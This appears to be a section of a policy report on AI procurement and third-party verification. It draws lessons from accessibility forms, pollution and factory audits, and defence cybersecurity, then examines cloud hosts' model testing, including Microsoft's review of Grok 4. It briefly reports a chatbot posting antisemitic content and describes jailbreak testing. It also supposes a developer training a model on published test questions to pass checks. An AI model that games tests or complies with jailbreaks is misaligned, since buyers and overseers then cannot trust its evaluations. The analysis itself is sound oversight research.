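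Manufacturers also changed, at least for a while. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied six technology companies for the National Council on Disability's *Design for Inclusion* (2004). Some had begun working on accessibility while planning their response to Section 508, and others had revived older programmes because of it. Testing products for accessibility was among the most common measures. Section 508, a purchasing rule, had prompted companies to run new tests, which is more than sceptics would expect.

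The tests often had little effect on the products. Companies that tested only after development was complete couldn't make their products much more accessible. Four of the six had set up accessibility offices, but these had very little control over design decisions. None of the six knew of a sale lost because an official was trying to comply with Section 508, and at least one was reconsidering its commitment because accessible features had made so little difference to federal purchases. The companies had responded to the threat of losing business, and their interest began to fade when the loss didn't come.

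The paperwork lasted better. Vendors report on their products, requirement by requirement, in a standard form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template. Some states copied parts of the federal standard, and a Microsoft manager urged them to adopt the same template, according to Government Technology's *Building a Standard*. University libraries began asking for the form when they bought access to journals and databases.

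In *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation*, DeLancey (2015), a librarian, compared 17 vendors' accessibility forms with automated scans of three pages from each product. Sixteen of the 17 forms contained discrepancies. The software could check 189 entries, and in 37 of them, about one in five, the vendor claimed full compliance or said the requirement didn't apply, but the scan found a fault. One vendor took nine months to send its accessibility form. Another wrote that its online forms "should" work with assistive technology but gave no sign of having tried them.

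Five years later, Zavala and Reidsma (2020), in *Trust, But Verify*, spot-checked seven large vendors and found that each had faults not listed on its form. Taylor & Francis, which claimed to meet every guideline, had the most problems. Oxford University Press had disclosed serious faults in 2017, and all of them remained more than two years later. Still, after reading detailed reviews by other libraries, Zavala and Reidsma concluded that vendors had made "remarkable improvements" over two decades. Purchasing pressure probably contributed, but disability lawsuits and international web standards may have too, and nobody can observe how the same market would have developed without Section 508.

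Federal figures on accessibility suggest that pressure on vendors weakens at the verification stage. Of the 60 agencies that described their practices for GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, 48 per cent said they almost always put accessibility requirements in their requests for bids, but only 30 per cent said they almost always verified what the vendor delivered. Agencies that were better at testing and fixing faults had better results when their technology was tested, but agencies with better purchasing procedures did not do meaningfully better. Agencies also complained that vendors' conformance reports were inconsistent or unreliable.

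Agencies reported these figures themselves, and their overall accessibility score of 1.96 out of 5 covers web pages and documents that they may have written without any vendor. The software figures are more relevant, but agencies had tested only about 5 per cent of the software they owned. Of the software they tested, 47 per cent fully conformed. The Justice Department was supposed to report on compliance every two years, but it went more than a decade without issuing a report, according to Government Executive (2025).

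Accessibility is also easier to check than most AI hazards. A library employee can press the Tab key and see whether the cursor gets stuck. If many vendors' forms were wrong about faults so easy to find, buyers have no reason to assume that documents about dangerous capabilities are more accurate.

### Shared costs, spot checks and renewals

Customers can pool their testing, just as a developer can spread the cost of one test over many customers. The Big Ten Academic Alliance, a group of US universities, commissioned detailed accessibility reviews of library databases and published the results for any library to use. By February 2020 it had 65 reports. DeLancey had pointed out that having every library test the same products would be redundant and too expensive. Similarly, ten hospitals that use the same version of a model could share one set of medication questions and the pharmacists' time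 needed to mark the answers.

Zavala and Reidsma had two reservations about testing on that scale. Libraries already paid steeply rising fees, and now they were also doing the vendors' quality control. The results also went out of date whenever a vendor released new software. Hospitals would have the same problem with every model update.

Their alternative was a quick check on whether to trust the vendor's own report. They read the Big Ten reviews to find faults that recurred in nearly every product, then looked for those faults with a free browser tool and a keyboard. Each test took three to five minutes, and testing all seven vendors took less than an hour and a half, including detailed notes. They considered it a good sign when a vendor admitted partial compliance and a warning when one claimed perfection. An agency could check a model card the same way by rerunning a few of the reported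 tests on the version it plans to buy. If the scores don't match, the agency has a reason to distrust the rest of the card.

Buyers who want to test a product should secure the right to do so in the contract. One vendor told DeLancey's library that it couldn't scan the product, although the licence contained no such restriction. The University of Washington Libraries' *Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing* describes a more organised approach, in which staff run a keyboard test before each purchase or renewal and negotiate accessibility terms. Cloud hosts are better placed to test than either library because they run the models on their own machines.

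Repeat purchases further strengthen the buyer's leverage. As a rough illustration, suppose a medication test would cost Corvane $30,000, and the hospital group's business brings it $40,000 a year in profit. If Corvane skips the test, there is a 50% chance that the hospital group notices and, if it does, a 50% chance that it leaves. With one year of business at stake, Corvane's expected loss is a quarter of $40,000, or $10,000, so skipping the test is cheaper. With five years at stake, the expected loss rises to $50,000, which is more than the test costs.

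Both chances depend on the buyer. Zavala and Reidsma planned to bring their notes to the next round of licence negotiations, where they would finally have leverage over Oxford's old faults. A hospital that automatically renews its licence gives up this leverage, however long it remains a customer.

### How much leverage buyers have

The same calculation shows that, for frontier developers, the optimistic view assumes that the buyer's business is large enough to matter, that the buyer could switch suppliers, and that it would actually do so over safety. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is relevant to all three assumptions.

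Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). *The Thirty-Minute Proof*, by the blogger seldondance, put that at less than 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $14 billion. Spread over the two years, it comes to about 0.7 per cent. A company can afford to lose that much, and Anthropic refused when the Pentagon told it to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A single hospital or bank probably accounts for an even smaller share of a developer's revenue than the Pentagon, one of the world's largest buyers. A smaller developer with a few big customers would find it much harder to refuse.

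But the government's leverage went beyond the value of its own contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales to other companies that do business with the Pentagon, and the president ordered every agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued, and a court temporarily blocked both measures, but Tillipman argues that by then every other frontier developer had seen the possible consequences of defying the government.

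The Pentagon also had other suppliers to turn to, at least in principle. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the designation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he assumed that xAI would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. But a model already in use was harder to replace. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Anthropic's model, Claude, that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A buyer's threat to leave is therefore most credible before the buyer builds its work around a model. Even then, switching helps only if the rival does better on the point in dispute, so a hospital gains nothing by leaving Corvane over a weak test if the other developers have no test at all.

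The weakest assumption here seems to be that buyers want safety, since the Pentagon was using its purchasing power to get fewer restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. He also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

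That dispute was about permitted uses, and a military buyer could want an unrestricted model and still test it thoroughly. Other signs are mixed. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* criticised a defence bill that, as proposed, would have rolled back requirements to test whether contractors' products do what they promise. But the administration that wanted fewer restrictions also asked developers for early access to their models, to learn how capable the models were of cyberattacks. Governments have strong reasons to pay for that knowledge, and a developer that resists a test of its model's hacking ability may face far more pressure than one that neglects to test its model's medical advice.

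## The case that it depends on checking: certificates in other industries

A buyer that wants safety and has the money to insist on it can still get only paperwork if it never checks what the supplier sends. On the third view of purchasing, suppliers decide how much of the promised work to do for each customer. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor argued this in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), using a survey of firms in China with ISO 9000 certificates, which cover quality management. All of these firms had passed an outside audit, but some used the required procedures in their daily work and others kept them largely for show. A firm's choice depended on whether its customers cared about the standard, whether they monitored the firm, and whether it expected them to punish a lapse.

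A survey like this can't settle which came first, since careful firms may attract demanding customers. But its result fits research on ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management. ISO 14001 requires a site to set targets and review its progress, but it doesn't limit how much the site pollutes. Researchers found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities. Facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it badly did not. A customer who saw only the certificates couldn't have told which facilities had implemented it well. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI certificate, also covers a management system, so its holders may well vary in the same way.

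### When paperwork is the cheaper choice

Suppliers would behave differently towards different customers because some customers are more likely to discover skipped tests. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that Corvane, the developer in the hospital example, can run a real testing programme for $3.0 million or produce convincing paperwork for $0.2 million. It earns $20 million in profit from customers who would all leave if they discovered that it had skipped the tests. Paperwork saves Corvane $2.8 million, or 14 per cent of that profit, so testing pays only if the chance of discovery is above 14 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss from skipping the tests is $1.0 million, so Corvane files the paperwork.

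Now suppose that the $20 million comes from ten hospitals, at $2 million each, and that each hospital makes its own check with a 5 per cent chance of finding the problem. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 40 per cent. Corvane's loss then depends on whether that hospital tells the other nine or just leaves.

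| What the ten hospitals do | Corvane's expected loss of profit | Total cost of paperwork | Cost of real testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check separately and tell one another | $8.0m | $8.2m | $3.0m |
| Check separately and tell nobody | $1.0m | $1.2m | $3.0m |
| Rely on one certificate, whose auditor has a 5% chance of finding out | $1.0m | $1.2m | $3.0m |

Ten hospitals that don't share their findings put no more pressure on Corvane than a single certificate does. If they share findings, only three need to check, because three checks together have a 14.3 per cent chance of success, just over the threshold. Each hospital would prefer that the others do the checking.

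The 40 per cent figure assumes ten independent checks. If every hospital reruns the same published questions, which Corvane has already trained its model to answer, ten checks are hardly better than one. The result also depends on how likely hospitals are to leave once they learn the truth. If that chance were only one in four, Corvane's expected loss would fall from $8.0 million to $2.0 million, and paperwork would again be cheaper than testing.

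Unlike paperwork, real testing may reveal a fault and cause a costly delay. If the chance of this is one in ten and the delay costs $5 million, the threshold rises from 14 to 16.5 per cent. But testing may also prevent an accident that would cost the developer more than these ten customers are worth, which lowers the threshold.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The certificate in the example had a 5 per cent chance of exposing Corvane. In practice, that chance depends on the auditor's incentives, and suppliers usually choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. It is the strongest evidence for the third view because it assigned the new arrangement at random.

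Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (some $480 at the time), while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up, and lost.

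The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same spot. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

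The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Suspiciously, 73 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

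Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors can't be the main explanation for the fall. But some false reporting continued. The auditors' particulate readings still clustered below the limit more than the colleges' readings did.

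Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in water. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues traced this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time when its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but under 10 per cent of the time for plants less than one and a half times over. A plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report and apparently carried on as before. Similarly, an accurate safety report on an AI model may change nothing if the developer expects the buyer to tolerate a moderately bad score.

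The emissions result is less certain than the reporting result. Part of it comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine, including the plants' earlier violations. Around three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year. Some were probably exempt, but others may have chosen to risk a penalty rather than have a bad reading made public. An AI buyer would face the same problem if the developers with the worst results declined to submit any.

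The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. They thought some would fail alone. Higher pay without checks, for example, would probably just give auditors more money. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that auditors might eventually start colluding with the people who checked them. They estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

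### What auditors find in supplier factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands buy from factories they don't own, and many pay for audits of working conditions there. Some of these audits have failed terribly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*).

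To learn what affects an auditor's findings, researchers analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They counted the violations in each audit, such as child labour, excessive hours or blocked fire exits, and compared audits of the same factory over time. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations than when the brand paid. They recorded 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time and may grow friendly with the managers. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses in audit skills found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no detectable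 difference. Teams of men and women recorded 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams, possibly because the mostly female workers in these factories spoke more openly to women.

An 8 per cent difference is small compared with the results from Gujarat. One reason may be that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had less chance to choose a lenient auditor. The two studies also measured different things. Duflo and her co-authors could compare each audit with an independent reading, while Short's team had no second visit to compare with. Auditors may have missed many violations whoever paid them, and those violations would not appear in the count.

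The same limit makes the results of repeated audits hard to interpret. A factory's second audit found about one fewer violation than its first, and its fourth found nearly three fewer. The factories may have fixed their problems, or they may have learned what auditors look for. Customers face the same ambiguity when an AI developer's score on a fixed test improves with every version.

The companies that hired the auditors could have done more to get accurate reports. Their managers told the researchers that they chose an auditing firm with great care but mostly let it decide whom to send. The firms assigned auditors largely by language and availability, and very few clients tried to influence these choices, though they had the power to. An AI buyer makes a similar mistake if it asks for "independent evaluation" without asking who did the evaluation or how often they have worked for the developer.

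### Defence contractors that assessed themselves

The US Department of Defense has tried several ways of checking its suppliers' cybersecurity. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), written by an Air Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines that history for lessons about AI. At first, contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information only had to declare that they met the security rules, which is attestation, the lowest of the four levels of response.

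In 2019, an audit of nine contractors found that they failed to meet many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. The department then introduced three levels of assessment. A supplier's own assessment earned "low confidence", a review of its security plans with an interview earned "medium confidence", and only a visit to confirm that the supplier had carried out the plans earned "high confidence". A buyer of AI could grade the evidence it receives in much the same way, and most model cards would get the lowest grade.

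The department also proposed a tougher scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which most suppliers would have needed an outside assessment before bidding. Suppliers and agencies objected to the bureaucracy, and the proposal drew 850 public comments. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would decide which companies could compete for contracts, a decision he thought belonged to the government. In its revised plan, the department cut the number of suppliers that needed an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

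Cost was a large part of the dispute. The draft rule put the annual cost of a self-assessment at about $14,300 per company, against $37,000 for outside assessment and certification. For some 80,000 companies, the difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year, excluding the cost of the security measures themselves. A small machine shop may struggle to afford $37,000, but a frontier AI developer could pay it easily. The developer's main expense is the testing itself, especially for dangerous capabilities.

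Self-assessment continued to give poor results. Audits of 117 suppliers, reported in 2022, found hundreds of unmet security requirements. In a survey of 300 defence suppliers the same year, 70 per cent claimed compliance based on their own assessments, but only 13 per cent met the minimum requirements. Even if every compliant supplier had claimed compliance, fewer than one in five of the claims were true. False claims were common even though large contracts were at stake, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view that buying power forces suppliers to do real work.

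Some of these suppliers may have misunderstood the technical requirements rather than bluffed, and the department had made compliance harder. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that officials sometimes sent contractors documents without markings showing how to handle the contents, and didn't verify the security of contractors' networks. The rules had been mandatory since 2017, but the department didn't set out formal training for its own staff until 2020. In 2023, the inspector general found that staff weren't consistently completing it. Buyers need some competence of their own before they can punish suppliers fairly.

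FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, has been more widely accepted than CMMC. An outside assessor examines the service and sends a report to both the company and the government, and a government official then decides whether agencies may use it. Schoemaker attributes FedRAMP's wider acceptance to its needing far fewer audits and to the government keeping the final decision. He thinks the FedRAMP model would suit AI better, because an agency usually buys a particular AI product, which an assessor could examine without inspecting the whole company.

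FedRAMP also has an advantage over the old system in Gujarat because a government official makes a real decision based on the report. A refusal keeps the product out of federal agencies, so the programme can reach the level of gating. But an assessor who depends on the cloud company for future work would still have a reason to be lenient. In every audit market that Duflo and her co-authors knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

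Schoemaker advised the government to sort AI systems by risk and reserve audits for the riskier ones. He criticised the Biden administration's guidance for applying the same minimum practices to an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line and an AI-guided missile seeker. His advice would save money, but a supplier whose product fell into an unaudited category would have little reason to do more than file paperwork. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by choosing readings to recheck at random, so every auditor faced some chance of a repeat visit. An agency could audit all of its high-risk AI systems and a small random sample of the rest.

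The cybersecurity figures also measure only whether suppliers had the required controls, such as restrictions on who can open a file, not how often attackers broke in. A supplier could pass every assessment and still be easy to hack if the controls were the wrong ones. Bromley and Powell described this gap between means and ends.

### Checking AI developers

Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and colleges measured them by the same method, so when their numbers disagreed, the regulator could be fairly sure that somebody had made one up. AI buyers have no such agreed limit, and no agreed way to measure most hazards. Members of Congress wanted to make NIST's risk management framework compulsory for federal suppliers, but it was written as voluntary guidance. Schoemaker pointed out that NIST would have to revise it, or write a new standard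 with firm requirements, before anyone could assess a supplier's compliance.

Without such a standard, repeating a test can expose a false report more easily than it can expose a bad test. If the hospital reruns Corvane's pharmacy exam and gets the same score, it knows that Corvane reported honestly. But the exam is still weak evidence of how the model answers patients.

A test is easier to repeat on a language model than on a factory, though. Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could switch on their pollution controls for the day. A hospital can send Corvane's model 300 questions over several weeks, mixed in with ordinary queries, and Corvane would have trouble picking them out. This doesn't work for tests of dangerous capabilities, which need the developer's help, so the developer always knows about them in advance.

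A textile plant also changed little in the ten days that typically passed between an audit and the colleges' visit, but a developer may change its model in that time. If the hospital's score differs from Corvane's, Corvane can say that the hospital tested a different version, and it may be right. The contract therefore needs to identify the version tested and require Corvane to keep it available long enough for someone to repeat the tests. It should also specify which changes require a new test, or Corvane could pass with one version and sell another.

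Sanctions are harder to apply when there are few suppliers. In the previous year, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about 10 per cent of the plants in the experiment, and it could do without any one of them. A buyer that needs one of the most capable AI models has only a few developers to choose from, so its threat to switch is weak if they all send similar paperwork.

Buyers could use smaller penalties that they would be willing to impose. The regulator had required about 3 per cent of the plants to post a bank guarantee, which they could lose if they broke the rules again. An AI contract could similarly hold back a tenth of the fee until the developer fixes a fault and passes a retest. In the example with ten hospitals, a $2 million penalty that Corvane was certain to pay on discovery would deter it more than a 5 per cent chance of losing $20 million. But neither would be enough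 by itself. With a 40 per cent chance of discovery, the $2 million penalty has an expected cost of $0.8 million, less than the $2.8 million that Corvane saves by not testing.

Because there are few major developers, one team could recheck a sample of each one's results, and a single bad finding would concern a large share of buyers. Competitors would also have a motive to publicise it.

The shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough to assign them at random. The colleges that checked the firms' work could not compete with them for clients. AI evaluators often need a developer's cooperation to do their work, and an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may worry about getting access to the next model.

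Rotating evaluators would weaken those ties, but a new team has to learn the developer's systems before it can test them well. Duflo and her co-authors thought that in complicated fields, such as financial auditing, assigning an auditor for several years at a time might be better. In the factory data, familiarity was associated with 4 per cent fewer reported violations, which may be an acceptable loss for a team that knows where to look. Preventing the developer from dismissing the team or cutting its pay would matter more. A central buyer such as the GSA could do this by charging every developer it lists a standard fee, choosing the evaluators itself, and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

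## What cloud hosts test before they sell a model

Cloud hosts such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google run models on their own machines, so each could test every model before offering it to customers. Microsoft says it tests only a minority of the models in its catalogue, Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry).

### Models a host sells and models it only lists

Microsoft divides the more than 1,900 models in Foundry into two categories, according to its overview of the catalogue. It sells and supports the first group itself, under its own product terms. It has evaluated these models and reviews them internally against its Responsible AI standards. The second group, which makes up the vast majority, comes from "partners and community". For these, the developer provides the model card and licence terms, sets the price and decides how customers can deploy the model. Microsoft provides integration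 guidelines, but the developer typically validates the model.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* addresses the second group more directly, listing Anthropic's models and the open models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as examples of products that Microsoft has not evaluated. A bank that buys Anthropic's Claude through Foundry can call Microsoft's support desk, but for safety it depends on Anthropic's tests and its own. Claude is one of the most capable models in the catalogue, so whether Microsoft evaluates a model seems to depend on the commercial arrangement rather than the possible harm.

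Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI also offer other developers' models alongside their owners' models. Both companies provide filters that customers can put around a model, but adding a filter doesn't test the model. A model's presence in any of the three hosts' catalogues doesn't show that the host evaluated it, so a customer would have to ask.

Some of the checks that hosts run have little to do with how a model behaves. Microsoft scans high-visibility models for malware, known security flaws, hidden backdoors and signs of tampering, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. These scans protect the customer's computers, but a model could pass all of them and still give dangerous advice, such as telling a patient to take a fatal dose of a drug.

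Microsoft does measure behaviour for its safety leaderboard, which ranks models by how well they resist producing harmful content. An accompanying chart plots safety against quality, so that customers can see how much quality they would give up by choosing a safer model. Both help customers compare models, but neither sets a minimum score that a model must reach before Microsoft will sell it.

Microsoft also tells customers to run their own tests, whichever group a model belongs to, and offers them a testing tool. The tool uses one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write attacks on the customer's application, and a second copy to grade the application's answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It then reports a defect rate, the share of answers above a chosen level of severity.

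Microsoft acknowledges that the tool works best in English and that its questions about hate cover some groups defined by gender, race or nationality but none defined by religion or disability. In Microsoft's comparison, the automated grader agreed with human graders less often about violence and hate than about sexual content and self-harm, partly because the two followed different versions of the guidelines. A hospital would still need its pharmacists' 300 questions, since none of the tool's categories covers wrong medical advice.

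### How Grok 4 reached Microsoft's customers

The best-documented case of a host acting on its own tests concerns Grok, the family of models from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Microsoft became one of the first large cloud companies to sell access to a Grok model. The model, Grok 3, was more restricted on Microsoft's service than on Musk's social network X, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *xAI's Grok 3 Comes To Microsoft Azure*.

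On 8 July, the Grok chatbot on X began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the chatbot had been "too eager to please". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted that he and his team didn't mention the episode when they presented Grok 4 on the night of 9 July. xAI released the new model without a model card.

Microsoft had been preparing to sell Grok 4, but the posts alarmed the company. Its red teams spent July attacking the model, according to Tom Warren's article in The Verge, *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (2025). One of his sources described some of the early reports as "very ugly". By 7 August, Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch. Microsoft wouldn't comment on the record, so the account of July and early August rests on unnamed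 sources.

Microsoft began general sale of Grok 4 on 29 September, 82 days after the model's release. It said in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) that it had worked closely with xAI "over the last month" and had put the model through safety tests and compliance checks. It switched on its own filter, Azure AI Content Safety, by default. It also told customers that Grok 4 was not a model to "deploy and forget", and promised to keep hardening it and to publish new safety scores.

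Most of OpenAI's new models reach Microsoft's customers on the day of their release, so a delay of 82 days is long by comparison. Same-day releases were still happening in November 2026, when Microsoft put GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on general sale (Microsoft, 2026).

But Microsoft was already selling three other Grok models in Foundry when Grok 4 arrived, including two versions of Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model of similar ability. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September, so Microsoft was selling Grok 4 Fast no more than ten days later. Microsoft may have found fewer problems with it, or reused the work it had just done on Grok 4. Either way, its caution in the summer wasn't a general refusal to sell xAI's models.

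### What Microsoft found

Microsoft published its conclusions on the model's catalogue page, *Grok 4* (2025), where customers choosing a model could read them. It reported that Grok 4 was "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards.) Microsoft added that customers "should" use both its filter and a system safety message, a standing instruction given to the model before each conversation.

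Microsoft's assessment of a later version, which xAI documented in April 2026, was no better. Its model page, *grok-4-20-reasoning*, calls the model "less safe" than others Microsoft sells directly. The page reports higher risks of hateful, sexual and violent content and of content glorifying self-harm, as well as significantly higher jailbreak success rates. This time Microsoft required customers to use the filter and the safety message, but it warned that these safeguards would "probably not mitigate all the risks" because the model may produce kinds of harm that the filter doesn't cover.

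The written findings on both models contain no scores. Microsoft put the scores in a separate benchmark tab and a chart, so a purchasing official who files only the text of the page has a ranking that does not show how far apart the ranked models are.

A filter might not close that gap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed against a typical model and 300 against a weaker one, and that the filter catches nine in ten of the harmful answers. Five then get through from the typical model and 30 from the weaker one, still six times as many. If the filter can't detect a particular kind of harm, all 300 get through.

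xAI's own results look very different. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company reported that the model answered almost none of several thousand requests for help with serious crimes. Even when testers added a jailbreak, it answered no more than about 1 per cent. A reader who had only this document would think Grok 4 very hard to misuse.

Both companies may have reported honestly. In xAI's tests, which used requests that showed clear criminal intent, the model refused far more often when its standing instructions included the refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. Microsoft tested a wider range of offensive and harmful content, and may have used different instructions and attacks. xAI's results were less reassuring when the model could use tools. On a benchmark of harmful multistep tasks, the model complied with 14 per cent of the requests.

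xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company reused the refusal test from its Grok 4 card, an internal set of single requests. Reusing a test lets a developer compare versions, but the model can keep scoring well while an outsider keeps breaking it with different attacks. Microsoft's testing gave customers information that xAI's card lacked, including a comparison with other developers' models, which xAI had little reason to publish.

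Microsoft isn't a neutral judge, however. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models compete with Grok, and Musk had named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI. It also earns money whenever a customer uses Grok through Foundry. The stake and the lawsuit could bias Microsoft against Grok, while the revenue could bias it in Grok's favor, so the direction of any bias is unclear. These interests are still a good reason to want the scores and the test method along with the verdict.

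### Did Microsoft's demands produce xAI's model card?

xAI's card for Grok 4 carries a "last updated" date of 20 August 2025. That is six weeks after the model's release, after Microsoft's July red teaming and 40 days before general sale. An earlier version could have existed, but xAI hadn't published one by 17 July, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

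The dates alone can't establish that Microsoft caused xAI to publish the card. The order of events is what one would expect if Microsoft had required a card before selling the model, but neither the card nor Microsoft's announcement refers to any request from Microsoft, and xAI had other reasons to publish. Researchers at rival companies were criticising xAI in public, and one at Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". At a 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. The European Union's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and xAI mentions in the card that the versions it tested were available to customers in the EU.

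Even if Microsoft did ask for the card, xAI may have mostly disclosed results from earlier tests instead of running new ones. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said in July that it had already tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, as Nolan reported.

The card also describes changes to the model's standing instructions that made it refuse more harmful requests and lie less often. Microsoft's red team may have contributed to these changes. But xAI had started changing the instructions in July, after users noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Without dated versions of the instructions and test scores for each, nobody outside the two companies can tell which changes Microsoft prompted.

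xAI has kept publishing cards since then. It stated in the one for Grok 4 Fast that it had evaluated the model before release. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, however, the company gave the document's primary purpose as detailing what the model can do, to show where it is most useful. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out on 12 August 2026, and five days later the company corrected several of its results, including those on self-harm and honesty. A buyer who had saved the first version would have had the wrong safety scores on file within a week. The habit of producing a document has lasted, whatever first caused it, but that is weaker evidence than a safer model would be.

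### DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft moved much faster with R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pushed engineers to test and deploy it unusually quickly, and Warren writes that this set a new standard for success inside the company.

Microsoft tested R1 despite releasing it quickly. It told security staff at its customers that for "especially high-visibility models like DeepSeek R1" it has experts examine the source code and red teams attack the system before release. It also acknowledged that no scan can detect all malicious behaviour, and that its catalogue didn't yet label the models that had received this extra testing. Its description doesn't include what the red teams found or whether they asked for any changes, so there is no public evidence that R1's release depended on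 the results.

Microsoft says it chose R1 for extra scrutiny because of the model's visibility. Grok 4 also drew unusual caution after a week of very bad press. If publicity determines which models are tested most closely, a little-known model with the same faults could enter the catalogue after only a malware scan. Under a risk-based rule, scrutiny would depend instead on what a model can do and how many customers are likely to use it.

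Amazon and Google also offer DeepSeek's models, so none of the three hosts excluded the developer. For customers, the hosts differ in what they tested and which safeguards they turned on. Customers can't learn either of these from a host's decision to list the model.

Investments give hosts another reason to be lenient. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, and in November 2025 it announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which Amazon and Google had already backed heavily. A host that delays a model from a company it partly owns loses its own sales of the model and, as a shareholder, bears part of the developer's lost sales too.

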